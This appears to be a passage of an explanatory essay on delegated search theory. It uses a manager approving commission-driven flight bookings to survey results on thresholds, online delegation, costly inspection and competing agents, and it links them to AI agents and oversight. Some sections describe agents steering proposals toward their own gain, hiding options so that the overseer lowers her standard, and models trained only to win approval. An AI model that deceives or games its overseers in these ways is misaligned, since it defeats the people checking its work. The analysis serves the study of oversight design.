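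Economists have studied this kind of delegation since Bengt Holmström's doctoral thesis in the 1970s. *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (Kleinberg and Kleinberg, 2018) connected it to prophet inequalities. One of its examples is a regulator ruling on a merger. The companies know many ways to structure the merger and propose one that suits them, and the regulator can only accept or reject it.

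In their main model, the agent sees all the candidates and proposes one. An ordinary flight search, which returns many offers at once, works like this. Suppose it returns four seats:

| Seat | Value to the company | Commission |
|---|---|---|
| A | €90 | €50 |
| B | €150 | €40 |
| C | €250 | €30 |
| D | €320 | €20 |

Without a rule, the agent proposes seat A. If the manager announces that she will approve only seats worth at least €200 to the company, the agent proposes seat C, which pays the most of those. A minimum of €300 would have led it to propose seat D, which is better for the company. But she has to set the minimum before she knows what is on offer, and on another evening €300 might leave the engineer on the noon flight.

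Let $M = E[\max_i X_i]$ be the average value the company would get if it saw every seat and chose for itself. Kleinberg and Kleinberg show that a suitable minimum always gives the company at least half of $M$ on average, whatever the agent prefers.

### Why the agent's preferences don't matter

The manager's approval rule is now the threshold, and the prophet is the company choosing for itself. The agent's preferences act as the order of arrival. If we line up the seats from the highest commission to the lowest, the agent proposes the first one that meets the manager's minimum.

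The classical proof needs one change because this order can depend on the seats' values. For example, airlines might pay the highest commissions on their worst seats. Let the minimum be $t = M/2$, and let $q$ be the probability that no seat reaches it.

Whenever at least one seat reaches the minimum, the agent proposes one, so the baseline is again worth $(1-q)\,t$. If several seats reach it, we can't tell which one the agent will pick. But if only seat $i$ does, the agent has to propose seat $i$. The company therefore collects the excess $(X_i - t)^+$ at least whenever all the *other* seats fall short. That has probability at least $q$ and depends only on the other seats, so it is independent of $X_i$. Therefore

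$$E[\text{company's value}] \;\ge\; (1-q)\,t + q\sum_i E[(X_i - t)^+] \;\ge\; (1-q)\,t + q\,(M-t) = \tfrac{1}{2}M.$$

Kleinberg and Kleinberg make the same argument with Samuel-Cahn's median instead of $M/2$. *Optimal Matroid Prophets against Almighty Adversaries and Delegation* (Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues, 2026) gives the most general version, in which only the values to the company have to be independent of one another. The agent's gains may depend on those values, and on each other, in any way.

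However, the agent must gain something from every approval. If one airline pays no commission, the agent may propose nothing rather than that airline's seat. The company can fix this by also paying the agent a small fee for every booking.

The manager can't guarantee more than half, for the same reason as before. Suppose the agent earns a €20 commission on the certain €100 seat from the earlier example and €10 on the long shot, which is worth €10,000 one time in a hundred. If she approves the seat, the agent always proposes it, and if she doesn't, only the long shot is left. The company averages €100 either way, compared with €199 if it chose for itself.

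She could do better here by announcing that she will approve the €100 seat only 49% of the time, at random. Proposing that seat then earns the agent €9.80 on average, so it proposes the €10,000 seat whenever there is one, and the company averages about €149. But if the €100 seat paid a thousand times as much commission as the other, she could approve it at most one time in a thousand, and the advantage would almost disappear.

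A more elaborate procedure, such as asking the agent for a ranked list and choosing from it, wouldn't help either. Kleinberg and Kleinberg point out that the manager could work out every booking such a procedure might lead to if the agent answers in its own interest. If she announces that she will approve exactly those bookings, a single proposal gives the same result.

### What the manager needs to know

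The manager can set the minimum without knowing the commissions, but she needs to know how good the best seat is likely to be, which depends on how many seats the agent looks at. Kleinberg and Kleinberg conclude that knowing how hard the agent has searched matters more than knowing what it gains.

She can guarantee more than half if every seat's value has the same distribution and its commission is unrelated to its value. The agent's choice among the seats that reach the minimum is then effectively random, and a suitable minimum guarantees $1 - 1/e$, about 63%. In the earlier example with ten seats, each equally likely to be worth anything from €0 to €1,000, the best minimum is about €725. The company then averages about €828, or 91% of the €909 it would get by choosing for itself.

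Identical odds aren't enough if commission and value are linked. Suppose each seat is usually ordinary with a high commission, and very rarely excellent with a low one. If the manager approves ordinary seats, the agent proposes an ordinary seat even when an excellent one is available, and the limit is again one half.

If commission and value are unrelated and the manager can also see the commission, she can set a higher minimum value for seats that pay the agent more. This brings the guarantee close to 74.5% for long lists. The rule works like the one with a falling minimum, but the minimum depends on commission instead of time. Seats with a high commission face a high minimum, as seats at the start of the evening did under the earlier rule.

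Kleinberg and Kleinberg also cover an agent that must pay to find out whether an option is feasible. If checking costs $c_i$ and succeeds with probability $p_i$, the manager should compare $X_i - c_i/p_i$ with her minimum. This is the same discount as for an agent that pays for each request. The company is guaranteed half of what it could net by searching itself, counting the agent's costs as a loss in both cases. If the agent can check only a limited number of options, the guarantee is about 32%.

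### Several seats at once

If two engineers are stranded, a single minimum may not be enough. Suppose there are two ordinary seats worth €100 each, and a third that is worth €1,200 a quarter of the time and nothing otherwise. The ordinary seats pay more commission. If the manager approves any two seats, the agent books the ordinary ones and the company gets €200. If she approves at most one ordinary seat and reserves the other booking for the third, the company averages €400. If the company chose the seats itself, it would average €475.

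Abdi and colleagues, whose example this is, show that setting places aside in this way guarantees half whenever the limit is a matroid, such as a cap for each airline. A shared travel budget is harder. In *Improved Downward-Closed Delegation Bounds*, Abdi, Banihashem and colleagues (2026) cover every limit under which any part of a permitted selection is also permitted, which includes a shared budget. They guarantee just over 41% and prove that no rule can guarantee as much as 48.2%. For some of these limits, a chooser who meets the options one at a time can't guarantee any fixed share, so the company benefits from the agent seeing all the options first.

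### When the agent must decide as seats come up

Cancelled seats come up one at a time, and the agent must propose or drop each one before seeing the next. *Delegated Online Search* (Braun, Hahn and colleagues, 2022) studies this version. In its basic model, the agent makes one proposal, and the search ends whether or not the manager approves it.

Their example has two rounds. In euros, it could look like this:

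| Round | Chance | Value to the company | Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | €100 | €30 |
| 1 | 25% | €800 | €30 |
| 2 | 75% | €400 | €20 |
| 2 | 25% | €400 | €160 |

If the company did its own searching, it would take the first seat when that seat was worth €800 and otherwise wait for the second. It would average €500.

Now suppose the manager would approve the seat that pays the agent €160. The chance of getting that seat alone is worth €40 to the agent, more than the €30 it gets for any seat in the first round. The agent therefore always waits, even when the first seat is worth €800 to the company, and the company averages at most €400.

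Her best rule is to approve the first seat only if it is worth €800, and the second only if it pays €20. Waiting is then worth just €15 to the agent, so it proposes the €800 seat when it can. The company averages

$$0.25 \cdot 800 + 0.75 \cdot 0.75 \cdot 400 = 425$$

euros. To achieve this, the manager has to rule out a good €400 seat because it pays the agent too much. If she can't see the commissions, she can't tell the two €400 seats apart, and the company averages at most €400.

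#### Why the half is lost

The baseline in the proof for delegated search relied on the agent proposing a seat whenever one reached the minimum. An agent that sees seats one at a time may pass up such a seat in the hope of a higher commission and end the night with nothing. The manager can stop it from waiting only by refusing later seats, which the company then loses.

Braun and colleagues show that with $n$ seats the guarantee can fall to order $1/n$. Suppose twenty seats come up, each with a one in twenty chance of suiting the company, and all suitable seats are equally good. The commission comes in twenty sizes, each 160,000 times the next smaller one. All sizes are equally likely and unrelated to suitability.

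The agent won't propose a suitable seat now if the manager would approve one with a larger commission later. The better-paying seat has only a 1 in 400 chance of turning up at any given moment, but it pays at least 160,000 times as much. The commission on the seats that the manager can usefully approve therefore can't rise as the evening goes on. At most 39 of the 400 combinations of moment and commission can fit this pattern. Each produces a suitable seat with probability 1/400, so the company gets one on at most 9.75% of evenings, compared with 64% if it searched for itself.

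The manager can always secure $1/n$ by approving seats only from the round with the highest average value, which leaves the agent with nothing to wait for.

#### Giving the agent less reason to wait

The manager can recover part of the guarantee of one half if the agent can see a few seats ahead. With twenty seats and a view of the current seat and the next four, the manager can divide the evening into four blocks of five and approve seats only from the best block. The best seat in that block is worth, on average, at least a quarter as much as the best of all twenty. The agent sees the whole block, so an ordinary minimum secures half of that, or an eighth overall. In general, a lookahead of $k$ seats gives a guarantee of order $k/n$, and no rule can do better than that order.

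Allowing $k$ proposals has the same effect, but for a different reason. The manager insists on a proposal in each of $k$ consecutive rounds and ends the search if the agent skips one. The agent then has to show her every seat in those rounds, so she can search them herself. If she is willing to look at all $n$ seats, the company gets the full half back, but the agent no longer saves her any reading.

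It also helps if the agent's gains don't vary much. Suppose all commissions lie between €20 and €40. If the manager approves so few kinds of seat that the chance of another acceptable one later is below one half, waiting is worth less than €20, so the agent proposes the first acceptable seat it meets. With a rule of this kind, Braun and colleagues' analysis guarantees an eighth of the prophet's average. If the largest gain is $\alpha$ times the smallest, the guarantee is of order

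$$\frac{\log\log\alpha}{\log\alpha},$$

which shrinks slowly. But if the manager never learns the agent's gains, it drops to order $1/\alpha$. A company that uses a booking service's agent should therefore insist on seeing the commissions.

If the manager and the agent disagree about the relative worth of any two seats by at most a factor of $\beta$, the guarantee is at least of order $1/\log\beta$, as long as the manager can see the agent's gains. If she can't, she can still guarantee order $1/\beta$ by approving everything.

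The simplest remedy is to pay the agent the same amount for every approved booking. The agent then has no reason to pass up a seat that reaches the minimum, because a later one can't earn it more. This restores the classical threshold rule and its guarantee of one half for the company. An agent trained only to win approval has the same incentive. This is harmless if the manager measures each seat's value correctly, but otherwise the agent has no reason to prefer a good seat to one that only looks good.

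### Keeping to the rule

The manager has to stick to what she announced. Suppose her minimum is €200 and the agent proposes a seat worth only €90. Refusing it leaves the engineer on the noon flight, so she will be tempted to make an exception. If the agent expects her to give in, it will propose the seat with the highest commission every time, which makes the rule worthless. In the two-round example, she even has to refuse a seat worth €400.

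Software can make this easier, because a program can apply the rule without looking at the case. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) proposes "delegation envelopes" for AI agents. The agent may act on its own inside the envelope, must ask at the boundary, and must escalate or refrain outside it. When permission is uncertain, the required confidence rises with the severity of the action. The rules that Claude Code users write to let some commands run without a prompt are a simple version. But these rules determine which actions are permitted, and the guarantee of one half also requires a minimum value for the chosen action.

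### Checking what the agent proposes

The manager must also be able to tell what a proposed seat is worth, which is a strong assumption given how many dangerous commands Anthropic's testers let through.

In *Simple Delegated Choice*, Khodabakhsh, Pountourakis and Taggart (2024) study a principal who can't check the options' values and can only decide beforehand which options to allow. The agent's bias for or against each option is known. If the options' values are independent, a simple rule secures at least a third of what the best possible rule would. No constant share can be guaranteed if the agent also has an outside option that the principal can't rule out.

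In *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025), the agent may lie about a candidate's value, and the principal can pay to check it. Suppose each of 100 seats has a 1% chance of being worth €1,000 and is otherwise worthless, and the manager can check any seat for €10. If she checks seats herself, she nets nothing on average, because each check costs €10 and finds an average of €10 in value. If she lets the agent propose one seat and checks only that one, the agent has no reason to propose a worthless seat. The company then nets €990 on the 63% of evenings when there is a good seat, an average of about €628 per evening.

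But if a check costs €1,000, it is never worth making. An agent who strongly prefers one seat will then recommend that seat whatever its value, so the manager can do no better than book a seat at random, which is worth €10 on average. No rule can therefore guarantee a constant share of what the company would get if it could see every value for free.

The paper compares the manager with the best mechanism available to someone who has to pay the same costs. Let $c_i$ be the cost of checking seat $i$. If consulting the agent is free, even the best mechanism averages at most

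$$\max_i E[X_i] + E\big[\max_i (X_i - c_i)^+\big].$$

The manager can earn the first term by booking the seat with the highest average value without checking it. She can earn at least half of the second by checking only the agent's proposal and accepting it if its value minus the cost of the check meets a set minimum. If the better of these two plans averages $v$, the best mechanism averages at most $v + 2v$, so the better plan earns her at least a third of the best mechanism's average. That share rises to at least one half if all checks cost the same.

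Consulting the agent may itself have a cost. If that cost is a quarter of the second term, for example, the guarantee falls to a quarter. The paper also gives a guarantee for very high costs, but leaves open what happens for costs in between.

### Repeated searches and competing agents

With a single agent and no knowledge of the odds, the manager can't guarantee any fixed share, but she can learn over many evenings. *Regret Analysis of Repeated Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2023) shows that, under some technical conditions, her regret against the best fixed rule is of order $\sqrt{T\log T}$ over $T$ evenings if the agent always proposes the approved option it likes best that evening.

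A patient agent can prevent this by hiding seats. Suppose the same two seats come up every evening, one worth €400 with a commission of €10 and one worth €200 with a commission of €50. If the manager sets a minimum of €400 and the agent proposes nothing, she may conclude that no seat meets it and lower it to €200. The agent loses the €10 commission for a few evenings but earns €50 every evening afterwards. The paper proves that if the agent cares as much about distant evenings as about tonight, every learning rule can suffer regret proportional to $T$.

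An agent that discounts the future gains less from hiding seats, and the manager can reduce that gain further by delaying her response to its proposals. She can then learn under certain conditions, such as when she knows that every approval is worth at least a reasonable amount to the agent. If a different agent comes each evening, it has no future evenings to plan for, unless all the agents work for the same booking service.

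Competition can also help the manager. In *Delegating to Multiple Agents* (Shin, Rezaei and Hajiaghayi, 2023), several agents make proposals and only the one whose proposal wins gains anything. An agent that proposes a €210 seat for its commission risks losing to one that proposes a €300 seat. *Algorithmic Delegated Choice* (Hajiaghayi and Shin, 2025) reports that the manager can then secure a constant share of the company's best outcome without knowing the odds, if the agents have similar options and know each other's. It also reports a 2025 result by Bechtel and Dughmi that the share of a manager who does know the odds tends to 100% as the number of agents with similar options grows.

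*ALIGN* (2026) applies this approach to several language models that each propose an answer to the same problem. But the models must actually compete with each other. If they are copies of one agent that all maximise the same service's commission, none loses anything when another wins, so they could all propose the seat with the highest commission.

### Which model fits which agent?

The manager may refuse some seats for reasons the company's agent can't foresee. If the agent values seats as the company does, it can treat her answers as chance events in its search. The earlier parts of the theory then apply, and the agent should set the threshold.

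If the agent may be maximising something else, the manager should set the threshold herself and use the agent to search. This works best when the agent can see many options at once and she can check the one it proposes. A user who asks a coding agent for a single plan is in this position if the requirements are clear enough to test. The guaranteed half is then half the value of the best plan for the user, not of the plan the agent would score highest.

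A guaranteed minimum is not enough when an agent that waits for cancelled seats has its own aims. The company should first pay the agent the same for every approved booking, or have it show the manager each seat as it becomes available.
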